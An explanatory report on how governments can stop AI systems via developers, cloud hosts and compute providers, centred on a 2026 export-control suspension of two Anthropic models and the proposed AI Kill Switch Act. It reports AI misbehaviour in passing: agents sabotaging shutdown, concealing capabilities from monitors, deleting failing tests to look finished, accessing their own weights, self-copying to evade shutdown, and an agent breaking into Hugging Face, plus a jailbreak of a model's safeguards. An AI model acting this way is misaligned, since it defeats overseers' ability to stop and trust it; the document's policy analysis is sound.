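# How far governments can shut down AI systems through cloud and hosting providers

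## Where a deployed AI system runs and who can stop it

An AI system such as a chatbot or a coding agent is software, and at any moment it runs on particular computers. These may belong to the company that developed the system, a cloud company that rents out hardware, or the user. A government that wants to stop the system has to work through one of these parties, or through the firms that supply them with a building, a network connection or electricity.

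Governments may want to shut down an AI system or restrict access to it for different reasons. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used national security export controls to keep foreign nationals away from two models of the American developer Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). A more drastic reason is loss of control, in which human oversight no longer constrains what an AI system does. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) asked whether US authorities could stop such a system by cutting its electricity, and concluded that they could not lawfully do it fast enough. In both situations the practical options depend on where the system runs, how many copies exist and who administers the machines.

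### Training a model and running it

The core of a modern AI model is its weights, a file of numbers that the developer produces by training. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough hardware can run the model to produce outputs, which is called inference. The economic model *GATE* (2025) treats training as a fixed cost and inference as a recurring one. The developer pays for training once, and the weights can then be copied to any number of machines, but every use of the model takes some computing.

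A large training run takes weeks to months on tens of thousands of accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI (*Separating Intelligence from Inference*, 2026). These chips constantly exchange results as they adjust the model's weights, so with current technology they must be housed together (Heim, Fist and colleagues, *Governing Through the Cloud*, 2024).

Inference does not change a model's weights, and one person's request does not depend on another's, so two copies of a model can serve users in two different cities without exchanging anything. Each copy needs only enough chips to hold the weights and serve its own users. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights, is about as large as downloadable models get, and Hyperstack, a hardware rental company, ran it on 32 of NVIDIA's H100 accelerators for $64 an hour. Hyperstack has an interest in making this look easy, but NVIDIA's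 own guide gives similar requirements of 32 H200 chips or 16 of the newer GB200. A large training run uses hundreds of times more chips. The sites that could run a system are therefore "more numerous, smaller and less visible" than those that could have produced it, as Colgan and colleagues put it.

This asymmetry has limits. Thirty-two chips are enough to run one copy of Kimi K3 but not to serve the public, and the developers of the most capable models deploy them in very large data centres too. Developers also get better answers by letting a model work longer on each problem or try it many times, which Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* can take as much computing as a small training run. Ord (2025) argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that rapid growth in this kind of use would make open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, less important and reduce the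 need for power-intense data centres. This would both help and hinder a government that wants to be able to stop a system. Someone with only the weights would need many more chips to get the best out of the model, but those chips would not have to be in a few conspicuous places.

### The path of one request

Suppose a small firm sells a contract-review app built on Anthropic's model Claude. The firm buys access through Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic offers through Amazon's cloud company, AWS. A customer pastes a contract into the app and submits it.

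The firm can close its app, bar a customer or switch to a different model, but it has no power over anyone else's use of Claude. Ansari points out that running a model separates roles in a way that training does not, since the company that serves the model is often not the developer that trained it, and the user is separate from both.

The app sends the text to an API, an address at which one program can send requests to another. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, AWS checks the firm's credentials and bills it, while Anthropic operates the software that runs the model. So AWS can refuse the firm's login, and Anthropic can refuse the request or withdraw the model. Anthropic runs this service on AWS infrastructure, so it is in that sense also an AWS customer, with its own account. Suspending the small firm's account would stop one app, while suspending Anthropic's would stop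 everything Anthropic runs on AWS.

The model's weights are held in the memory of a group of accelerators, and whoever administers the servers can stop the program. In this case, AWS owns the hardware. Other developers own their data centres. Heim and colleagues count these companies as compute providers too, so that they could not avoid the proposed rules by describing their computing as internal use.

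A cloud company may own the data centre building or rent space in it. Under colocation, the tenant owns the machines and the landlord supplies the room, power and network connection. Different requests may also be processed in different buildings. Google Cloud's global endpoint lets Google process a request in any region that supports the model. Customers who want to know roughly where their requests are processed have to choose a regional endpoint, or a multi-region one that keeps requests within a broader area such as the United States. If an authority closes one data centre, the traffic may move to another.

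The answer travels back through transit providers, which carry traffic between networks, and internet exchanges, where networks connect. A large site usually has several such paths. Electricity comes from a utility and a grid operator, and the site has its own backup supply. Colgan and colleagues place these parties on a six-step ladder of responses, from monitoring by the developer to disconnection from the grid.

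Shutdowns become less precise at the lower layers of this path. The API operator can refuse one customer access to one model, but a landlord who turns off a data hall stops every machine in it, including those of tenants who have nothing to do with AI. The lower layers appeal to governments because a shutdown there does not depend on the developer's cooperation.

### Five kinds of deployment

**A closed model on the developer's own service** is the easiest case for a government, because the weights stay with the developer and the hosts it chooses, and users can only send requests. The developer can cut off one customer or all of them. Inference for closed models happens in the cloud, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), so a company such as AWS or Microsoft can often stop the service too.

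**A closed model in a cloud company's marketplace.** Cloud companies also sell other developers' models, and the product name gives customers little indication of who runs them. AWS runs the models on Amazon Bedrock. It keeps a separate deployment account for each model provider in each region, copies the provider's software into it and gives the provider no access, according to AWS's *Data protection*. On Microsoft Foundry, Claude can run on Microsoft's Azure hardware, but Anthropic operates the inference. Anthropic announced this in *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*, and Microsoft Azure confirms it. Google Cloud offers one version of Claude that Google manages and another that Anthropic manages. If a government told Anthropic to switch Claude off, Anthropic could do so directly on Foundry but would have to get AWS to act on Bedrock.

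Each platform's operator decides when to withdraw an old model. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired Claude Sonnet 4 on June 15, 2026 from the platforms it operates, while Amazon and Google set their own dates. Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*, a page recent enough to list the later Claude Fable 5.1, still shows Sonnet 4 as "deprecated", which in Anthropic's usage means that it continues to work. Customers can also hold accounts on several platforms. Anthropic's own API, Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS use separate pools of hardware, and Anthropic tells customers they can move work from one to another if one fails. A complete shutdown therefore has to cover every platform that offers the model.

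Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on July 27, 2026. Running the model requires neither Moonshot's permission nor its software. The vLLM project announced in *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) that its open-source program for serving models supported Kimi K3 from the first day. Moonshot therefore cannot shut down a copy running on machines that someone else rents. The compute provider can, by suspending the customer's account or turning off the machines, but the customer can keep the weights elsewhere and rent from a competitor the next day.

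A **self-hosted model** runs on hardware the user owns or controls, such as a laptop or a machine in a company's own server room, so no provider can switch it off. Ansari lists small, efficient versions of capable models, made for consumer hardware, among the developments that move control away from the large clouds. A government has to deal with the owner instead, if it knows who the owner is.

**Copies outside the developer's control.** Closed weights can also end up on machines that the developer cannot reach. The clearest documented example is Claude at the Pentagon. In March 2026 a senior official justified excluding Anthropic from defence contracts partly on the ground that the company might disable its model during a military operation. Anthropic sued. The US District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), found that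 Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model once it is on the department's systems. The company also cannot see what the department asks the model. The evidence came from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in offering it, but the government did not rebut it and retreated from its original claim.

Licensing a model to a private firm can also leave the developer unable to stop it. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses closed weights, trains them further for commercial hacking work and runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a colocation centre. The developer's contract governs what the firm may build, but the developer cannot operate or stop the agent. A developer would also be unable to stop a model run from stolen weights. In the Pentagon's case, the department and its contractors can still turn the model off, even though the developer cannot.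 A foreign government with its own copy would be much harder to stop. Ansari rated twenty ways of governing inference and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

### Four meanings of "shutdown"

People use the word for at least four outcomes, and an authority that achieves one of them has not necessarily achieved the next.

The mildest measure is **blocking some users** while the model keeps running for others. On its face, the American order of June 2026 did only this. It told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it saw no other way to be sure of complying.

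**Stopping inference** means that the model no longer produces outputs on the machines in question. For example, API requests to a model that Anthropic has retired return an error. The developer can bring a stopped model back if it still has the weights. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

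**Deleting the weights** goes further, and is harder the more copies there are. A closed model on one company's servers may exist only on a few storage systems and their backups. A model offered through a marketplace has more copies, since Bedrock alone has a deployment account for each provider in every region it serves. Nobody has a list of everyone who has downloaded an open-weight model, so an authority could delete every copy it knew of and still not know whether others remained.

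**Preventing a restart** is the most demanding outcome. It requires either that no usable copy survives or that, for as long as the concern lasts, nobody with a copy gets enough hardware to run it. Restarting is quick. Hyperstack had Kimi K3 answering requests eleven minutes after launching the serving software. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that cutting power at one site is unlikely to work against an agent that can copy itself to new machines faster than officials can find it and issue an order.

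The table shows which parties have the technical ability to stop inference in each of the five deployments. Whether the law lets a government compel them to do so is a separate question.

| Deployment | Developer | Cloud or other compute provider | Building, network and power firms | Customer or owner who runs the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model on the developer's own service | Yes, for one customer or for all | Yes, if the developer rents its hardware | Yes, site by site; traffic may move to other sites | The developer itself runs it |
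| Closed model in a cloud marketplace | Directly on Foundry; on Bedrock only through AWS | Yes | Yes, site by site; traffic may move to other sites | Can stop only its own use |
| Open-weight model on rented hardware | No | Yes, on its own machines; the customer can go elsewhere | Yes, at that site | Yes |
| Self-hosted model | No | There is none | Can cut the owner's connection or power, but the model may run offline or on backup power | Yes |
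| Copy outside the developer's control | No | Yes, if the copy is on rented machines and the provider can identify it | Yes, if someone can locate the machines | Yes, unless the operator is unwilling or has lost control too |

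## Orders to the developer: the June 2026 shutdown and the AI Kill Switch bill

The most direct way for a government to stop a closed model is to order the developer to switch it off. In June 2026 the US government used export control law in this way for the first time, against two Anthropic models, and both were offline worldwide the same evening. The order affected far more people than its wording covered, and its legal basis was doubtful. Six weeks later two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would create a shutdown power specifically for AI.

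### From launch to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use, and smaller AI systems called classifiers blocked requests that looked like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went only to a small group of organisations doing defensive cybersecurity. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Reuters report in Dawn, 2026).

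Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives two differing accounts of what happened after the government learned of the researchers' report. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that the company refused. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem.

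Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday, June 12. From then on, the company needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not comply. About four hours later, at 9:26 pm, AWS posted a notice that it was revoking access, going by the timestamp in Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026). By midnight Anthropic had disabled both models for all users, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

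Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials the following Monday, and talks continued almost daily. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter allowing more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5, as Semafor reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use it again. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5, and he reserved the right to change the terms. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on July 1, nineteen days after the shutdown.

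By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding work. Anthropic promised the government early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff to help officials test them, and computing power for the tests. None of this was listed as a condition in the June 12 letter. The shutdown gave Commerce bargaining power, and Anthropic made these commitments while its most capable public model was off the market or about to return.

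### The "is informed" letter

The June 12 order was an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, uses such letters to tell one company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies immediately, without the public comment period that a new regulation would normally need. BIS has often used these letters to stop American firms from selling chips or chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes such letters as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented.

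BIS can also send an "is informed" letter without approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had gone through no interagency review and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026). The tool's main attraction is its speed, which comes in large part from the lack of outside checks.

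Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The second is section 744.22(b), a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will obtain an item.

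Neither fit the letter easily. The military intelligence rule concerns a defined set of countries, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country, including close allies. The 2018 act requires an interagency process and public notice to identify emerging technologies. Two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick in a June 18 letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), whether he had followed that process and, if not, why he thought he could skip it.

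It is also unclear whether using a hosted model is an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But a Fable 5 user receives only answers, not the weights or source code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026, the House had also passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to bring remote access under export control, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

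One reply open to the government is that access may leak some of the technology, because a competitor can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own system on the answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing chatbots to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreign national the finished program as a deemed export. If that possibility is not enough to make a program controlled, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should be enough for a chatbot.

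Rozenshtein considers another theory, under which the model's answers are the technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. This theory would support a control on dangerous answers, but it would support a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop those answers, which the two sides disputed. Rozenshtein thinks the weights fit the law best, but they stay on the servers when someone uses the model as a service. A control on weights alone would have barred some of Anthropic's foreign researchers but would not have affected ordinary users.

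In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless bases the case for the government on the purpose of export controls. On this argument, the controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and they exist to govern dual-use capabilities such as a frontier model. This is a fair point about the law's purpose, but it does not settle whether answering a prompt "releases" anything.

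On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington to have the order set aside, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, before the court had ruled.

In November 2026 BIS moved its formal rules away from models and towards chips. An interim rule removed the export control on model weights, which the Biden administration had introduced in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. The rule also restricted foreign companies' remote access to computing power, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Although the listed control on weights is gone, BIS may still send developers a letter. At the July hearing, S&P Global reported, Kessler warned that BIS could restrict the models of any developer that ignored the executive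 order of June 2. Under that order, developers can voluntarily give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release.

### Why everyone lost access

The order's terms allowed Americans to keep using Fable 5, but a ban on foreign nationals is much harder to apply than a ban on foreign countries. A developer can estimate a user's location from an internet address, but not their nationality. The order covered a Canadian engineer working in Seattle on a visa, but not an American citizen travelling in France. To tell them apart, the developer would have needed reliable information about each user's nationality or residence status.

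The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Many people also use Claude through another firm's product. In the contract-review app described earlier, Anthropic's customer is the small firm that built the app, and Anthropic has no direct relationship with the person who pastes in the contract. Because mistakes carried criminal penalties, switching the models off for everybody was the only safe way to comply at short notice.

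The letter of June 26 avoided this problem. Lutnick attached a list of about a hundred approved organisations and allowed their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 as well, so Anthropic had to identify the organisations but not check each user's nationality. A selective order can therefore work if officials name the permitted customers, though everyone else stays cut off. Access limited to a list would be a poor substitute for a consumer service, and Fable 5, which had one, came back only when the controls ended.

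The shutdown was also precise in that it was enforced at the model level. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running throughout, and customers could switch to them.

### Amazon and the other clouds

Amazon, the source of the warning, is a major investor in Anthropic, supplies much of the computing Anthropic depends on, and sells Claude to its own customers through Bedrock. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took part in the company's contacts with the government before the order (*Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*, which ran in the Los Angeles Times). Amazon said that governments often consult it on security risks and declined to discuss details. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had called the White House, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call".

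AWS itself runs the models on Bedrock, so it could have withdrawn Fable 5 as soon as its researchers found the flaw, but it kept offering the model until the evening of June 12. *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (IsDown, 2026) reproduces the notice in which AWS explained that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions. The government had ordered Anthropic to act, and AWS turned off the models on its own platform at Anthropic's request. Commerce did not need to send AWS an order, because both companies cooperated within hours.

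Microsoft Foundry customers lost Fable 5 at the same time, as did users of GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, according to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could withdraw the models from Foundry directly. Anthropic's announcement of June 30 confirms that the model was also removed from Google Cloud, which it lists among the platforms where Anthropic still had to restore access, but it does not specify who removed it. Google manages one version of Claude there and Anthropic manages another, so either or both may have had to act.

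Smaller intermediaries followed. Vercel, which gives programmers access to many companies' models through one service, suspended Fable 5 for all its users. It cited the government's directive, although Commerce had addressed that letter only to Anthropic. Its notice, *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*, told customers that Vercel did not know whether the model would return. In practice, Vercel had little choice, because Anthropic had stopped serving the model.

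Access returned slightly less uniformly. On June 30 Anthropic promised its own users access the next day but said only that it would re-enable AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry "as quickly as possible". The Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod found Bedrock working again on July 1, in *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Google Cloud and Foundry have no equally exact date, though *Fable's Return and Fallout* places the return of all three platforms soon after July 1.

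### The dispute over the evidence

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. He did not publish evidence for this. Sacks said that the flaw Amazon had found allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Semafor reported that officials were also concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That would be a reason to restrict Mythos 5 to trusted partners, but it has little to do with a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards.

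Anthropic objected that the flaw was narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. In its later tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability. These included Anthropic's older Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A letter to an American developer could not have taken Kimi K2.7 off the market. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result, but it named the models, so others could check. The government has not published a competing analysis. Kessler said only that another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was responsible for the relevant assessments. Anthropic says that researchers from the center tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

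The public evidence supports Anthropic's position on this flaw, although officials may have had information they could not release. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions, partly because defenders use the same capabilities to find and repair weaknesses before attackers find them.

In its June 12 statement, Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe deployments, provided that a statute made the process transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. It objected that this order met none of those conditions, and that recalling every model with a narrow flaw would stop nearly all new releases. Rozenshtein reached a similar conclusion about the process but considered the legal authority at least plausible. Critics also asked why Commerce had singled out Anthropic, since the government reportedly had no plans to restrict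 comparable models. The Pentagon had earlier labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and that dispute made it natural to suspect retaliation.

R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, objected to any use of export controls on software. It argued that such controls work where there are physical chokepoints and inspectors can track goods by serial number. This is a good objection to controlling files that anyone can copy, but a weaker one to controlling a closed model, because the servers that the developer and its chosen hosts control are also a chokepoint. In June, Commerce could cut off access to the model for everyone but had no good way to cut it off for foreigners only.

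Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the order "a massive wake-up call" for anyone who had hoped Washington would not use this leverage. The European Commission said the episode underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty. Each such order gives foreign customers another reason to prefer models that Washington cannot shut down, including open-weight ones, which makes later orders less effective. Nobody has yet measured how many customers have switched.

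### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), on July 23. Drafting began before OpenAI disclosed, on July 21, that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. The text that Lieu published carries a drafting date of July 13. Lieu had also signed the June 18 letter questioning the order against Anthropic.

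The bill would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at market prices for cloud computing in the United States. A company would have to meet three conditions to fall under it:

- It operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one.
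- It offers the technology to others through a programmatic interface, a hosted service or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The Secretary would have to revise the definitions within 90 days of enactment and then every year.

The bill would require the companies it covers to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. In writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version, and whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. Anthropic's experience suggests that the largest developers can already do most of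 this. They routinely suspend accounts, but sorting users by a characteristic they have never recorded would be harder.

**What counts as an incident.** The bill lists four kinds of event, none of which counts if it happens in structured testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
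- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The loss-of-control clause has no threshold of harm, and read literally it could include a coding agent that deletes a failing test to make its work appear finished. The bill's own examples are more serious, such as a system changing its own safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights without permission. The Secretary would have to narrow the clause in practice to avoid receiving a great many reports.

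**The order.** After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that an incident has occurred, the Secretary may order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company must then preserve the weights and usage records, notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. Homeland Security must verify compliance by audit or inspection and report to Congress. The bill sets no deadline in hours, only "as soon as practicable". Because the company must keep the weights, the order would stop a system without deleting it, and investigators could examine what went wrong.

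**Review and fines.** The company has 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, and the system stays off in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the petition fails. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, within 60 days of its issue. Fines run up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions and $2 million a day for other violations. At the maximum rate, a company that only just met the revenue condition would lose a year's worth of that revenue in 25 days. The fines would threaten the largest developers much less, but Homeland Security could also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order.

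The bill's process is more open than a confidential letter, with a defined trigger and a route to a court. It would probably not have authorised the June shutdown, because Amazon's researchers had found the flaw in testing, and there was no known harm and no sign that the model was pursuing goals of its own. The bill also doesn't repeal any part of export control law, so even if Congress passed it, Commerce could still send another developer the kind of letter that Anthropic received.

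### Who would fall outside the bill

A cloud company that resells a model could well come under the act. On Bedrock, AWS operates the models and offers them to others as a hosted service, so it meets the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on its sales and on how officials count them. The standing duty applies to a covered technology "of such covered entity", so AWS could argue that Claude is Anthropic's technology and that the duty falls on Anthropic alone. But the definition of a covered entity includes companies that merely operate a system, which suggests that the duty applies to AWS too. An order to both companies would avoid the argument, and the June shutdown showed that an order to the developer may be enough if the host cooperates.

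A cloud company that only rents out hardware would probably fall outside the bill. If a customer loads an open-weight model onto rented chips, the cloud company supplies the machines but does not offer the model to anyone. The customer would usually be far too small to meet the revenue condition. Colgan and colleagues describe a scenario in which a mid-sized firm trains licensed weights into a hacking agent and runs it on leased capacity. That firm would fall outside the bill for the same reason.

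A developer that only publishes weights would also fall outside the bill under its present definitions. It does not operate the model for others, and a download is hard to describe as a hosted service or a programmatic interface. It may also earn nothing from the model. The factors for the Secretary to consider when revising the definitions include how developers make weights available, so a later rule might try to cover these developers. Such a rule could affect whether a developer publishes its next model, but it could not create a way to shut down models already published.

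The revenue condition may exclude new models at first, because it is based on income from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If this means the particular system, a model like Fable 5, released in June 2026, would have earned nothing in 2025 and could not meet the condition until 2027 at the earliest. If it means all of a company's qualifying systems together, a large developer's new model would meet the condition from the day of release. The second reading makes more sense given what the sponsors want, but the wording should be made explicit.

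The bill also has a gap for systems that a company uses only internally. It covers technology offered to third parties and excludes incidents in structured testing. For these reasons, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the question of whether the bill would cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

### Objections and rival bills

Security practitioners have raised two main worries about a kill switch. Charlotte Wilson of the security firm Check Point told ITPro, in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, that AI now runs on phones, laptops and networks as well as in data centres, and "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". This is true of copied models, but much less so of the large hosted services to which Lieu's bill applies. Gary Barlet of Illumio, another security firm, worried that if the switch did work, businesses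 that depend on the model would lose essential processes overnight. The June shutdown supports this concern, although customers then could fall back on older Claude models, whereas an order against a developer's whole range would leave them only its competitors' models.

Lawmakers have proposed several alternatives, which differ mainly in who would decide on a shutdown and when. The AI Emergency Button Act, from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require a kill switch in advanced models sold in the United States but leave the decision to use it with the company. On September 16 Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked the request, as Anews reported in *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul argued that such an open-ended mandate could cover search engines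 and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into prescription analysis. He instead proposed a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as a delay. Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, introduced a bill of the same name in the House on September 24.

Paul's objection is weaker against Lieu's bill, because its thresholds for computing cost and revenue exclude most medical software companies. Kennedy's version avoids giving officials a power they might abuse, but it does not address a company that wants to keep a dangerous model running. Sacks described Anthropic as such a company in June.

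The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, goes further than Lieu's bill. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on the same day. Alongside provisions on safety plans and outside audits, it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). So the government could act before an incident, and against AI still in development. The bill is with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and, if he could combine the bill with related ones, a floor vote in December.

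Three other proposals from September deal with shutdown less directly. On September 23, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The bipartisan Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on September 15, would have NIST, the federal standards agency, write guidelines for discovering, tracking and controlling AI agents. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were reworking a 2023 bill, and drafts reportedly made AI companies legally responsible for mitigating harms from their models. None of the September proposals has become law.

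States have done little on shutdown itself. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The state does have a frontier safety law, but the FRONTIER Act as introduced would move regulation of this field to the federal government. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would let more protective state laws stand, but the bill's text had not appeared a week later. Oregon's governor ordered officials on September 23 to consider a kill switch for some of the systems the state buys, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. The kill switch would be a condition of purchase and would give the state no power over other users.

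Lieu's own bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26. He has gained influence since introducing it, as House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on November 18. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, supports the general idea of a kill switch. Lieu wants a vote before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Without one, he will have to reintroduce the bill in the next Congress.

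## What a compute provider can see and switch off

When a customer runs an open-weight model on rented chips and refuses to shut it down, a government can turn to the compute provider. The provider knows who rents its chips and how heavily the chips are used, but it usually doesn't know which model they are running, so it is hard to tell which machines to switch off.

### Four roles for compute providers

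In 2024 Heim and colleagues proposed that governments use compute providers as intermediaries, much as they use banks to enforce rules against money laundering. They also compared compute providers to airlines, which keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding to some travellers. A compute provider would have four roles. As a securer, it would protect model weights and other valuable data from theft. As a record keeper, it would retain information about who used its hardware and how much. As a verifier, it would check who its customers are and whether they are doing what they declared. As an enforcer, it would limit or cut off access for customers who broke the rules.

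The proposal covered only customers with enough computing power to develop or deploy the most capable models, which leaves out most cloud users. One weak point is the close relationship between some providers and developers, such as Amazon and Anthropic. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude in false reporting. They suggested extra outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme.

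They also rated how feasible each role was in early 2024, based partly on interviews with six commercial providers. They considered record keeping highly feasible, because providers already keep detailed records for billing and maintenance. Providers' security was good enough against opportunistic thieves but not against expert, well-funded ones. Providers could likely check the identities of the few customers who rent very large clusters.

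Heim and colleagues rated account-level enforcement, which cuts off a customer's whole account, as highly feasible and said it was already common. They wrote that model-level enforcement, which stops one particular model wherever it runs on the provider's hardware, was "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data", but thought further technical work might change this.

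Suppose an authority told a cloud company to stop every copy of Kimi K3 on its machines. The company would have to search the machines used by all its AI customers and compare the files there with the published weights. Even that might miss some copies, because a customer who trains the model a little further, or compresses it to save memory, ends up with a different file.

The 2024 rating was about rented hardware. Heim and colleagues excluded services that offer ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider, so the withdrawal of Fable 5 from Amazon Bedrock does not contradict the rating. Enforcement against individual models is practical in a marketplace like Bedrock because the operator knows which model is which.

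Some developments since 2024 have made it harder for providers to tell what customers are doing on rented hardware. All the largest clouds now let customers hide their data even while a program is using it. Developers also rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and the training rewards the better ones. This kind of training includes a great deal of inference, so it is harder to tell training and inference apart from outside.

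### What billing and hardware records show

Providers can still learn a good deal without opening a customer's files. The table summarises Heim and colleagues' 2024 findings on the records providers could use.

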